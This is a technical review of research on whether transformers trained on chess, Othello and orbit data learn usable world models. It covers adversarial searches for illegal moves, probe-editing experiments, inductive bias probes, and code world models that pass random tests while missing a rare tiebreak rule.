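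The networks trained on 8 million games or more did very well on the usual test, choosing legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time on 10,000 unseen games. This agrees with *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021), which found that transformers trained on enough games can track pieces and predict legal moves with high accuracy.

For the search, each network played 1,000 games, and every game started with a different ten-move opening from that network's training data. The table gives the share of games in which each of two networks broke a rule. Both learned by ordinary next-token prediction, one from 10 million random games and the other from 16 million human games on the website Lichess.

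| How the program chose White's moves | Random-game network | Lichess network, familiar openings | Lichess network, after 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of an illegal reply | 97% | about 38% | 86% |
| At random | 67% | 11% | 50% |
| Largest probe error | 54% | about 6% | 25% |
| Lowest probability | 52% | about 7% | 37% |
| Highest probability | 17% | 29% | 35% |

If the random-game network made errors independently at its usual rate of 0.14%, it would break a rule in about 9% of games with 70 replies. The search does much better because the errors are concentrated in certain positions, and the probabilities of illegal replies help locate them.

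The Lichess network fails much more often when games start from unfamiliar positions. The strongest search found an illegal move in 67% of games after 20 random opening moves, 79% after 40, and 86% after 60. Familiar openings hid gaps in the network's knowledge of the rules, as they also did in tests against random moves. Even at 86%, this network failed less often than the random-game network did from familiar openings. Training on good games may teach the rules fairly well, but ordinary tests can still overstate how well a network has learned them.

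### What counts as breaking a rule

About half of the failures in the 97% figure are false endings rather than illegal moves. The networks also predict a marker for the end of the game, and predicting it too early counts as an error. Against the random-game network, the strongest search produced an illegal move in 44.5% of games and a false ending in 50.2%. A false ending is a mistake about the rules here, since every game in the random collection ended in checkmate or in a draw that the rules require. Still, saying that a search "breaks" a chess network in 97% of games may suggest that it produces an illegal move in all of them.

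These two categories do not cover every failure. With random moves against the same network, 67% of games had a failure, but the two categories account for only 26% of games. The other failures may include malformed moves such as e8q, which has no starting square. Random play found illegal moves in 9.3% of games, and the search found them nearly five times as often, a larger advantage than on the headline measure.

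Most of the illegal moves fall into a few types. Networks often chose a piece that could not move, for instance because it was blocked or because the king was in check. They also jumped over pieces or moved the king next to the other king. Networks trained on random games did worst on king moves, while those trained on large collections of better games by next-token prediction did worst on pawn moves. An attempt to move a piece from an empty square clearly suggests that the network represents the board incorrectly, but an attempt to move a blocked piece could come from an error about either the board or the rule.

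Game length also affects the failure rate. The next table shows the results of the strongest search against the four networks trained on 10 million random games.

| Training objective | Games with an error | Average moves after the opening |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | 97% | 52 |
| All legal options | 99% | 81 |
| Next token and board | 98% | 50 |
| All legal options and board | 99% | 95 |

Training on all the legal options did not improve the results in the first column, but it kept the games going much longer before an error (second column). Many of these networks became unreliable as soon as a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the networks lack a representation of the board that works at any game length. But the networks number each place in their input, and the later numbers were never used in training.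 When Balogh and Jelasity repeated the experiment with 24 networks of the LLaMA type, which handle places in the input differently, some could still predict legal moves beyond 150 moves. At least part of the weakness therefore comes from the networks' design and is little evidence of how well they represent chess.

The main result did not depend on that design. The strongest search exposed errors in 98% of games with the LLaMA version of the random-game network and in 66% with the LLaMA version of the Lichess network. When the original two networks picked at random among their four most probable tokens, the search still succeeded in 96% and 65% of games, respectively.

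### Do chess networks use the decoded board?

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the boards their probes decode have no causal role in most of the networks' predictions. This seems to conflict with the Othello experiments, in which editing the decoded board changed the predicted moves to match.

Making the probe less accurate rarely makes the network break the rules more often. When the program chose moves to maximise the probe's error, the probe became much less accurate, but the random-game network broke the rules less often than it did against random moves (54% compared with 67%).

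Another reason comes from gradients. A gradient shows which change to the network's activations would increase an error fastest. Balogh and Jelasity computed one gradient for the probe's error and another for the error in the predicted move, then measured the cosine distance between them:

distance = 1 − (g₁ · g₂) / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖)

A distance of 0 means the gradients point the same way, and 1 means they are at right angles. The averages ranged from 0.966 to 1.000, so a small change that makes the probe worse has almost no effect on the move prediction. However, the activations have 768 dimensions, and two unrelated directions in a space that large are nearly always close to a right angle. The probe also has to classify all 64 squares, while the next move may depend on only a few of them. The result shows no close link between the two tasks in the layer tested, but it doesn't rule out a link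 elsewhere in the network.

Third, if the network picked its moves from the decoded board, its illegal moves should usually be legal on that board. For example, a network might move a rook through a pawn because its board has no pawn there. In the games that targeted the probe, only 14% of the random-game network's illegal moves and 19% of the Lichess network's were legal on the decoded board. (One sentence in the paper describes this ratio the other way round, but only this reading supports its argument.) Most of the illegal moves therefore did not come from mistakes in the decoded board. But a network that read the board correctly and then applied a faulty rule would also make moves that are illegal on the decoded board. The test shows that a wrong board seldom causes an illegal move, but it doesn't show that the network ignores the board.

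Editing experiments address the question more directly and give a different answer for chess. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained networks on 16 million Lichess games and found linear probes that classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly. In each test, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move, such as a pawn on c2, and subtracted the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" from the activations, leaving the text of the game unchanged. Before the edit, only about 41% of the network's moves were legal on a board with that piece removed, because the network often still moved it. After the edit, 92% were legal in a 16-layer network and 90% in an 8-layer one.

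The edited networks also moved other pieces onto the vacated c2 square, which is illegal on the real board. The share of their moves that were legal on the real board fell from almost 100% to between 82% and 85%. So the edit changed what the networks treated as possible elsewhere on the board, rather than only discouraging moves from c2. It was less precise than the Othello edits, and it also blurred the positions of other pawns.

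The two chess studies may disagree because they examined different layers. Karvonen also edited one layer at a time in the 8-layer network.

| Layer edited | Moves legal on the edited board |
|---|---|
| None | 41.0% |
| 1 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% |
| 3 | 47.6% |
| 4 | 73.4% |
| 5 | 85.5% |
| 6 | 77.2% |
| 7 | 56.8% |
| 8 | 42.5% |

Editing the last layer made almost no difference, and Balogh and Jelasity's probes read only that layer. By then, the network may have finished using the board to choose a move, even though probes can still read the board there. *MetaOthello* (2026) gives a similar explanation for networks trained on variants of Othello: a change at the last layer can't correct what earlier layers have computed. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* reports that Othello networks use the board only in certain layers and at certain stages of the game.

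This explanation is plausible but untested, because the networks also differ in size, and Karvonen's networks read the games one character at a time. Editing a middle layer of Balogh and Jelasity's networks would test it decisively. Until someone does that, Balogh and Jelasity's evidence counts against the board in the last layer, and Karvonen's evidence supports the view that a chess network can use a board in its middle layers.

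Neither study justifies trusting a probe's accuracy alone. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that probes on an untrained chess network score 0.89 for castling rights, because those rights correlate with the move number and the form of the game's text. Karvonen's probes for the contents of the squares reached only about 75% on untrained networks, so training added information about the board.

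### What a counterexample proves

A single illegal move after a legal sequence proves that a network is unsound. The proof requires only a correct chess program to check the game, not a probability threshold, a probe or a theory of how the network works. All 24 networks are unsound by this standard.

A failed search proves much less than a successful one. The strongest search found no error in about 62% of the Lichess network's games from familiar openings, but the same network failed in most games that began with random moves. Even if a search never found an error, one with a longer look-ahead, a different opening or a better score might. Proving soundness by testing alone would require checking every legal sequence, which is impossible for chess. The success rate therefore measures how easily one search finds errors from one set of openings. A developer who trained the network on the discovered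 errors would have to search again.

The same kind of search works on a rule model, with some changes. The tester needs the model's answer in each position and a simulator of the true rules. But rules for `legal` usually give a yes or no, so the search has no probabilities to guide it towards positions where the model is close to an error. A tester could instead choose moves that reach rarely tested rules, or moves after which the model gets the most facts about the next state wrong. The comparison can also be more thorough than with a network, because a rule model lists all the moves it considers legal, so the tester can check for missing moves as well as illegal ones.

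For some rule models, a proof can replace the search. Suppose the model and the specification are both finite automata, and the model of three-round Rock Paper Scissors wrongly allows a fourth round. A program can run the two automata side by side and visit every pair of states they can reach together. It will find a pair in which the model allows another throw and the specification doesn't, and the path to that pair is a counterexample. If no such pair exists, the model never allows an illegal sequence. Kleinberg and Mullainathan use a more general result. An algorithm can always decide whether a given finite automaton accepts every string that a context-free grammar generates, even though such grammars can describe nested structures that no finite automaton can. The automaton for chess is too large for this method, so a readable set of chess rules would need either testing or a proof that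 works on the rules themselves.

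## Does the network use the game's state or a shortcut?

The best-studied networks seem to use both the game's state and shortcuts. A network can work out the true state of a game without replaying every move, and it can also ignore any part of the state that its next prediction doesn't need. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested Othello networks that almost always predicted legal moves. When they trained these networks further on new tasks, the networks tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. Researchers disagree about whether this means such networks lack a world model.

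### Reaching the right state in fewer steps

A transformer such as Othello-GPT has too few layers to replay a game one move at a time. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that it can use a shortcut instead. They define a shortcut as a method that computes every state exactly, using a number of layers that grows more slowly than the number of moves.

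Suppose a switch is either on or off, and each move either flips it or leaves it alone. Two flips in a row are the same as leaving it alone, so a network can combine neighbouring moves without first computing the switch's state. It can then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Seven rounds are enough for 100 moves, because 2⁷ is 128. This kind of method works for every finite automaton. For the switch, a network can also count the flips and check whether the total is odd, which takes only one layer. The colour of an Othello disc likewise depends on whether it has flipped an odd or even number of times.

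These shortcuts are harmless because they always give the right state. But a network has to learn from examples, and it may learn only part of a shortcut. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on random sequences of 100 moves from 19 automata. For every finite automaton, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences of the same kind. For the switch, an average of half the moves in training were flips. Accuracy fell as the share of flips in the test sequences moved away from half, and also when the sequences were longer.

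Liu and colleagues suspect that the network counts the flips correctly but has memorised which totals are odd. In about 99.8% of the training sequences, the total would be between 35 and 65, so the network would have no examples of a total of 90.

| Method | 50 flips in 100 moves | 90 flips in 100 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Replay every move | correct | correct |
| Combine moves in pairs | correct | correct |
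| Count the flips and divide by two | correct | correct |
| Count the flips and look up the total in a memorised list | correct | unreliable |

An ordinary test can't show whether a network uses the game's state or a shortcut, but a specification gives the right answer for any sequence of moves, so the network can also be tested on unusual ones. Recurrent networks, which update a memory after each move, made no mistakes in these tests. Transformers also did well if they learned to write out each state and focus on recent ones.

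### Keeping only part of the state

A different kind of shortcut discards information. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, define it using the smallest summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the full record does. Two histories h and h′ have the same summary if

P(future | h) = P(future | h′)

If two different game states always lead to the same predictions, a network can treat them as one without predicting less accurately. For example, in Rock Paper Scissors between random players, states that differ only in score lead to the same predictions.

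Brodjian and colleagues tested this idea by changing the rules of Othello. In one variant, players may place a disc next to any of their own discs. In another, discs never flip, and a third combines both changes. The researchers trained the same kind of network on each version, changed the colour of one disc in its internal representation, and compared the predicted moves with those legal on the edited board. They made these edits in several ways, including pushing the activations along the direction found by a linear probe and replacing them with activations computed from the edited board. For the edits, a score of +1 means that the predictions match the edited board, and −1 means that they still match the original one. A probe score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the most common content of each square.

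| Rules | Linear probe score | Edit along the probe's direction | Edit by replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent placement, with flips | 0.947 | +0.35 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent placement, no flips | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.93 |

In the last variant, every game fills the same checkerboard, so a disc's square determines its colour. A probe can read the colour perfectly, even from an untrained network, but the network does not need to represent colour separately, and editing the colour has no effect. In standard Othello, where colour affects which moves are legal, the edits work. The rules of the game therefore affect whether a network learns a state that researchers can edit.

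A failed edit doesn't prove that the state is missing. In the third variant, legal moves depend on colour, yet both edits failed. Fitting the replacement method to a single point in the game, instead of to all points at once, raised its score to +0.86. That network represents the board in a usable form, but how it stores the board seems to change during the game.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues looked for a world model by training networks further and examining their inductive bias, which is a learner's tendency to generalise in one way rather than another when several ways fit the data. They argue that if a network uses the board to represent a game, a new fact about one board should carry over to every sequence of moves that leads to that board.

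Their test, the inductive bias probe, invents such facts. For Othello, it gives each board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tunes the network on 100 labelled sequences of moves. Fine-tuning means training an already trained network a little more on a new task. The fine-tuned network then predicts labels for other sequences. The researchers repeat this with 100 different sets of labels, starting from the original network each time, and calculate two scores:

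R-IB = E[same(m(x), m(x′)) | φ(x) = φ(x′)]

D-IB = 1 − E[same(m(x), m(x′)) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)]

Here x and x′ are sequences of moves, φ(x) is the state that x leads to, and m(x) is the label the fine-tuned network predicts. The function "same" is 1 if the two labels agree and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over pairs of sequences and sets of labels. R-IB measures whether the network gives the same label to sequences that reach the same board. D-IB measures whether it gives different labels to sequences that reach different boards.

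In cumulative Connect-4, only the number of discs in each column matters, so the sequences 1,2 and 2,1 lead to one state, and 3,4 and 4,3 lead to another. In this example, the training data contains labels only for 1,2 and 4,3. The table shows how three imaginary models would label all four sequences, in the order above.

| Labels for 1,2 and 4,3 | Tracks the discs | Checks whether the column numbers rise | Treats all sequences alike |
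|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| **R-IB** | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **D-IB** | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The second model fits both training examples in every row but generalises by the wrong property. Even the correct model has a D-IB of only 0.5, because two different states receive the same random label half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. (One passage in their appendix describes the scale the other way round, but it also says that larger values are better.)

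### Othello scores with and without training

The study tested five types of network. Each type appears twice in the next table, once after training on Othello games and once with random weights. The untrained networks received the same 100 labelled examples as the trained ones.

| Network | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, trained on Othello | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, trained on Othello |
|---|---|---|---|---|
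| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

The trained transformer's most probable move was legal 99.9% of the time, but training on Othello left the transformer's R-IB almost unchanged and lowered its D-IB from 0.843 to 0.624. In the other four network types, training raised R-IB and lowered D-IB. A high D-IB means little by itself, since a network that labels sequences almost at random will also give different boards different labels. The untrained RNN seems to label sequences in roughly this way.

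The untrained transformer is harder to explain, because both of its scores are fairly high even though it knows nothing about Othello. The choice of test sequences may be the reason. They come from 210 openings that play the same ten moves in different orders and reach the same board. Vafa and colleagues chose these openings so that a network couldn't recognise a board just from which moves had occurred. But the test also includes the shorter beginnings of these openings, which contain different sets of moves, so a network could use the moves alone to distinguish many of the boards. If the untrained transformer does this, its scores reflect a shortcut in the test, and it is hard to tell from a score of 0.7 whether a network knows the board.

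The scores also depend on how much labelled data the network receives. With 10 examples instead of 100, the trained transformer's R-IB was 0.862 and its D-IB was 0.363. With 500 examples, its R-IB was 0.578 and its D-IB was 0.853.

The probe gave clearer results in a simpler world, a line of five positions on which an agent can step left, step right or stay. Training raised one of the LSTM's scores from 0.456 to 0.782 and the other from 0.718 to 0.921. The transformer reached only 0.483 and 0.677, although every network's most probable move was always legal.

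### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues then looked for what the networks use instead of the full board. Two Othello boards can differ in the colour of several discs and still have the same legal moves. The researchers therefore split D-IB into one score for pairs with the same legal moves and another for pairs with different legal moves. The transformer scored 0.458 on the first kind and 0.625 on the second, so it was more likely to confuse boards with the same legal moves. The other four types of network showed the same pattern. The study gives no untrained baseline for this comparison, so some of the difference could come from similarities between the sequences themselves.

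A second experiment supports the finding. The researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole board. Its boards were often wrong, but the wrong boards frequently had the same legal moves as the true board. The network had recovered enough of the board for its original task.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain why training would have this effect. They divided the squares of each board into those that affect the legal next moves and those that don't. Linear probes read the first group more accurately at every layer, and the gap was larger in deeper layers. But the probes still read the second group better than chance.

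A network can learn about a square in three ways. The square may help predict the next move. It may help with later moves, because a transformer can use what it computed earlier in the game. Or the network may need the same calculation at another point in the game, and it uses the same weights throughout. Rofin and colleagues retrained the network and measured how far each of the three pushed it towards its final representation of each square. The table gives 95% confidence intervals.

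| Source of the training signal | Squares that affect the next moves | Other squares |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next move | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Predicting later moves | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Sharing weights across the game | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For squares that don't affect the next moves, the first signal is indistinguishable from zero, while the other two are positive. The network therefore learns the whole board, but some parts less reliably than others. This conclusion is more moderate than saying the network knows only the legal moves.

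### Good orbits, wrong forces

In the study's physics example, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions with an R² above 0.9999, on a scale where 1 is perfect and always guessing a planet's average position scores 0. Planets move so little between observations that predicting no movement would score about 0.998. But the network's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that prediction's, so it had learned a great deal about orbits.

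The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force on each planet. For five samples of solar systems, they used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind the network's predictions. In the formulas, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them.

| Source | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
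| Sample 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the formulas don't include the distance. As a check, the researchers gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities. The same search recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions in all five samples, so the search itself can find the right answer.

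Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. However, a single fine-tuned network produced all five sets of predictions. If those predictions follow no simple law, a search for simple formulas may well return a different poor fit each time. The result is strong evidence that the fine-tuned network doesn't apply Newton's law, but weak evidence that it contains five other laws.

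### From Kepler to Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Kepler to Newton* that a transformer can learn about forces if it is trained in a way that favors this. They made three changes.

They began with how the original network received positions. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. At the start of training, two neighbouring bins were as unrelated as two distant ones. A linear probe could recover the coordinates from the trained network's tokens with an R² of only 0.86, which is a poor basis for calculating distances. Using fewer bins helped, but giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers was simpler.

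This created another problem. When the network predicted many steps in a row, small errors built up, and the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. The researchers therefore added random noise to the positions during training so that the network learned to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With the best amount of noise, networks using ordinary numbers predicted orbits better than those using tokens, at every amount of training data.

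The third change limited how much of the past the network received as input. By Newton's laws, two recent positions are enough to predict the next one if the time between them is short. With a longer history, a network can instead fit an ellipse to the orbit, as Johannes Kepler did, and continue the curve. The table shows approximately how well linear probes could read each kind of quantity.

| Positions the network can see | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
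|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with the longer history also predicted orbits more accurately. Its model of orbits was good but differed from the one Newton's laws describe. This network is the better choice for someone who only wants to know where a planet will be next month.

The reply shows that a network's design influences which model it learns, but doesn't repeat the test that the original network failed. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues used probes to look for forces, whereas Vafa and colleagues measured how the network generalised after fine-tuning. The reply's data was also simpler. Every planet orbited a fixed sun of the same mass, so the gravitational pull depended only on the planet's position. A network could represent force well in this setting and still fail when masses vary.

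The third change wouldn't help Othello-GPT either, because two moves in Othello reveal very little about the board, whereas two positions of a planet contain nearly everything needed to predict its orbit. For the change to help, the network would need to be given the board after each move. Rule learners already work this way. The `next` relation in GDL depends only on the current state and the players' moves, so a learned rule can't rely on the earlier history even if that would fit the data.

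### Why the automaton tests gave a different answer

In 2024, the Othello network trained on random games passed the automaton tests almost perfectly. This seems to conflict with the 2025 results, because a network that confuses boards with the same legal moves should go wrong a few moves later, when the legal moves differ.

A transformer can reread the entire list of moves at every step, so it can put off working out a disc's colour until the colour matters. The automaton tests check only which moves the network allows, so they don't detect whether it tracked the colour before then. The inductive bias probe tests how the network generalises from new labels, and there is no particular reason to expect a network that allows the right moves to generalise board by board. The two studies also used different networks, so nobody has shown that the same network passes one test and fails the other.

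An experiment by Brodjian and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained networks on a simple world of two moving discs, seen as a row of pixels from a fixed point. Edits along a linear probe's direction scored only +0.21. The score rose to +0.55 when they rendered each new frame from a different viewpoint and made the network summarise the past before receiving the next viewpoint. The improvement disappeared when the last stage of the network had access to the whole history. A network is more likely to form a complete, reusable state if it can't access the history later.

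### Does failed transfer mean that no world model exists?

A failed transfer test shows that fine-tuning did not make good use of the state. The network may still represent the state and use it for its original task.

The 2025 study contains evidence for this distinction. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned their networks on three ordinary questions about the Othello board: which colour has more discs, whether black has more discs in the top or bottom half, and whether black has more discs along the edge. These are the transformer's results.

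| Question | Accuracy, untrained | Accuracy, trained on Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Which colour has more discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Top or bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Edge squares | 96.7% | 99.6% |

All five types of network did better on all three questions if they had first learned to predict Othello moves, so something they had learned about the board was useful for new tasks.

The study claims that networks with better probe scores transfer better. It combines the two scores as R-IB / (1 − D-IB) and reports correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 between this ratio and the transfer results, but omits their signs. The correlations with accuracy, calculated from the published scores, are about −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96, so networks with a higher ratio tended to do worse on the questions about the board. The untrained RNN, an extreme case, accounts for part of this, but in four of the five types of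 network, training on Othello lowered the ratio while raising accuracy on all three questions. The probe scores are therefore a poor guide to whether a network can reuse what it has learned about the board.

The random labels in the inductive bias probe may be one reason. A network that represents boards square by square will probably give similar labels to two boards that differ by one disc, which is sensible for most questions about a board. The probe assigns the two boards' labels independently, so it counts this similarity as a failure to distinguish states.

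*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) shows more directly that fine-tuning can bypass a world model. Park trained a transformer on seven kinds of geometric question about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two cities. The network never received any coordinates, but its activations came to form a recognisable map of the world. Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the network on questions about them.

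A network fine-tuned on angle questions about the new cities could also use those cities in the other kinds of question, but one fine-tuned on distance questions could use them only for distances. Combining distance questions with another kind also gave worse results than training on the better of the two kinds alone. A probe trained on the original cities misplaced the new ones by nearly ten times as much if the fine-tuning had included distances. A network that had the invented cities from the start placed them as accurately as any others, so they were not inherently difficult. The original map was present throughout, but the network seems to have stored the new cities elsewhere when it was fine-tuned on distances. Park found a correlation and doesn't explain the mechanism.

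Representing the game's state more clearly inside a network can make later training more effective. In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta and Leslie (2025) trained transformers on Rubik's Cubes and gave some of the networks the extra task of predicting the cube's state. This task made the state easier to read and edit inside the network. Networks with more readable states improved more during reinforcement learning, especially on harder cubes.

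A failed transfer test is a practical problem for anyone adapting a network to a new task, whatever the cause. To find the cause, researchers could train the same small classifier on different layers of one Othello network, with the same 100 labels each time. Brodjian and colleagues found that edits to the network's representation of the board work best in the middle layers and fail in the later ones, where the network computes its moves. If the classifier generalised according to the board from the middle layers but not from the last one, the network would have a world model that ordinary fine-tuning does not use.

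## Can a readable rule model pass its tests and still be wrong?

A program can predict every move of its test games correctly and still lose because it lacks a single rule. Aguilar Martín built such a case in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*. The tests came from games between random players, who seldom reached the positions where the missing rule applied, but skilled players often did. The program was readable, but it contained no faulty line for a reader to find because the error was an omission.

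### A tiebreak that random players rarely see

Lehrach and colleagues found that a code world model can pass every test drawn from random play and still make mistakes in new games. Aguilar Martín asked how much such mistakes matter when a planner relies on the model.

The study added a tiebreak to the 5×5 chess-like game from Lehrach and colleagues' experiments. A player wins by capturing the opponent's general, and the original game is a draw if it reaches 100 moves, counting both players' moves. With the tiebreak, the player with more pieces at that point wins. In random play, 5.2% of games reached the limit and about half of those ended with equal numbers of pieces, so the tiebreak decided 76 of 3,000 games (2.5%).

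According to the paper, the tiebreak decides about half of the games between competent players (copies of a planner that simulates many continuations). The paper's other measurements suggest a smaller share, because the tiebreak can only decide games that reach the limit, and 43% did in one set of such games and 28% in another. On any of these figures, the tiebreak matters far more often in skilled play than in random play.

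To isolate the effect of the missing rule, Aguilar Martín gave a planner a handwritten program that was correct except for the tiebreak. That planner played 2,400 games against an identical planner that had the true rules. Language models also wrote programs, some from a complete rules text and some from a text without the tiebreak. A score is the share of games won, with a draw counting as half a win.

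| Program the planner used | Score against the true rules | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True rules | 0.495 | 0.475 to 0.515 |
| Handwritten, no tiebreak | 0.404 | 0.384 to 0.424 |
| Language model, complete text | 0.471 | 0.451 to 0.491 |
| Language model, text without tiebreak | 0.345 | 0.317 to 0.374 |

A program that leaves out the tiebreak rule can score 100% on random games that never trigger it. The program also agreed with the true rules on over 98% of the states that the planner visited. Its mistakes affect less than 1% of those states, so they barely change the average, but they are mistakes about who has won.

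The first two scores differ by 0.091, which is how much the missing rule hurts play. The 95% interval across 20 runs is 0.065 to 0.117.

The last row of the table covers only programs that passed their tests. GPT-5.4-mini wrote 20 programs from the incomplete text. For ten of them, the tiebreak decided none of the sampled games, and nine of those passed. The other ten failed because the recorded results contradicted them. The nine that passed had a play cost of 0.154, more than the missing rule should cause by itself. The paper attributes the excess to other flaws, but programs written from the complete text had a play cost of only 0.024, so flaws of that size would explain only part of the excess.

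### The danger formula

Let rarity be the probability that one random game triggers the rule. The probability that one game misses it is 1 − rarity, and the probability that N independent games all miss it is (1 − rarity)^N. Multiplying this by the play cost gives the expected loss from relying on the test:

danger = play cost × (1 − rarity)^N

The next table uses a play cost of 0.091 and a rarity of 0.025. The paper's table has higher figures because it uses a play cost of 0.12.

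| Random games in the test | Chance that all miss the tiebreak | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88% | 0.080 |
| 20 | 60% | 0.055 |
| 40 | 36% | 0.033 |
| 100 | 8% | 0.007 |

Lehrach and colleagues used five games. A tester needs 119 random games for a 95% chance of seeing this tiebreak, and about 3,000 for a rule that applies in one random game out of 1,000. The danger is an average over tests that catch the omission and tests that miss it, so once a program without the rule has passed, its user faces the full effect of the omission on play.

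The formula gives the exact probability of missing the rule if the games are independent and all the players choose moves in the same random way. It also assumes that the program lacks the rule whenever the rule does not appear in the sample, and that the test rejects the program whenever the rule does appear. Testing a repaired program on the same games again does not increase N.

The measured play cost depends on the planner and the opponent. Aguilar Martín assumes it stays constant when rarity changes, and tested this by raising the move limit from 30 to 100. The share of games that reached the limit fell from 44% to 7% in random play but stayed between 18% and 28% in skilled play, with no clear trend. This supports the assumption for this game, but it may not hold for others.

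One limit on the drop in performance from a faulty program can be proved. If the planner runs twice with the same random numbers, once with the true rules and once with the faulty program, the two games are identical until the planner queries the program about something it gets wrong. The drop in performance therefore can't exceed the probability that this happens during a game.

*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) extends the analysis to simulated physical systems, such as a cart on a track with a wall that the description leaves out. If two rules are missing, a tester needs the probability that a game triggers at least one of them. Multiplying the separate chances of missing each rule gives the wrong answer if the rules tend to apply in the same games.

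The follow-up also tested programs on fresh samples instead of the ones used to repair them. Of 650 programs that passed on their own samples, 40 failed on a fresh sample of the same size. In the tiebreak game, adding 40 fresh test games to 40 training games would lower the danger from 0.033 to 0.012.

If a program is wrong in more than 7.5% of random games, its chance of passing 40 fresh ones is below 5%. A tester can therefore be fairly confident that a program that passes is wrong in at most 7.5% of random games. The missing tiebreak causes errors in 2.5% of random games, well within that limit. The limit does not apply to games between skilled players.

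### Games where random tests were enough

Aguilar Martín first looked for this problem in ordinary games with complete rules and did not find it. Two language models wrote 30 programs for three games: tic-tac-toe on a 6×6 board, the 5×5 chess-like game without the tiebreak, and Trike, in which players place discs and move a shared pawn until it is surrounded. Twenty-three of the programs passed tests on 40 random games. Their accuracy on the states a planner visited differed from their accuracy on the test games by at most 0.8 percentage points.

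For ordinary tic-tac-toe, the study took a program that had passed its tests and checked it on all 5,478 reachable states. The check found no error that could affect play, which amounts to a proof that the program is correct for planning. The larger games have too many states for such a check.

Connect Four shows why the problem may be uncommon. Aguilar Martín invented five extra rules for it, such as a win for three discs in a vertical line in the centre. The rules that strongly affected skilled play also applied in 12% to 38% of random games, because random players reach by chance most positions that a planner can force. A test with 40 games would almost certainly reveal such a rule, but a test with five would have a slightly better than even chance of missing one that applies in 12% of random games.

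The tiebreak came from a deliberate search for a rule that is rare in random play but important in skilled play. The study proves that such rules can exist but does not estimate how many real games have one.

### More examples did not supply the missing rule

No learner can infer a rule from a sample that never triggers it. If no recorded game reaches a tiebreak, two programs that differ only in their tiebreak rule make identical predictions for every recorded move. No score based on those predictions can favour the correct program; only the rules text or the learner's prior assumptions can. Rule learners have this problem too. ILASP\* learned rules under which Untwisty Corridor never ends, because none of its training games ended.

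The language models failed to learn the tiebreak even when the sample contained it. The next table shows the attempts to teach it by example. Each score comes from one program and 30 or 40 games, except in the second row, which covers three programs.

| Evidence added | Tiebreak examples | Learned the rule? | Score, smaller model | Score, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | no | 0.28 | not tested |
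| Corrected records of the program's own games | 3 to 11 | no | 0.28 to 0.42 | not tested |
| Positions from real games | 54 | no | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Artificial positions | 120 | no | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Complete rules text and artificial positions | 120 | yes | 0.53 | not tested |

The scores are too imprecise to rank the methods, but the third column is clear. In a larger experiment, the two models wrote 120 programs, none of which included the tiebreak. The models worked from samples of 40, 120 or 200 games and got a fresh sample after each failed test.

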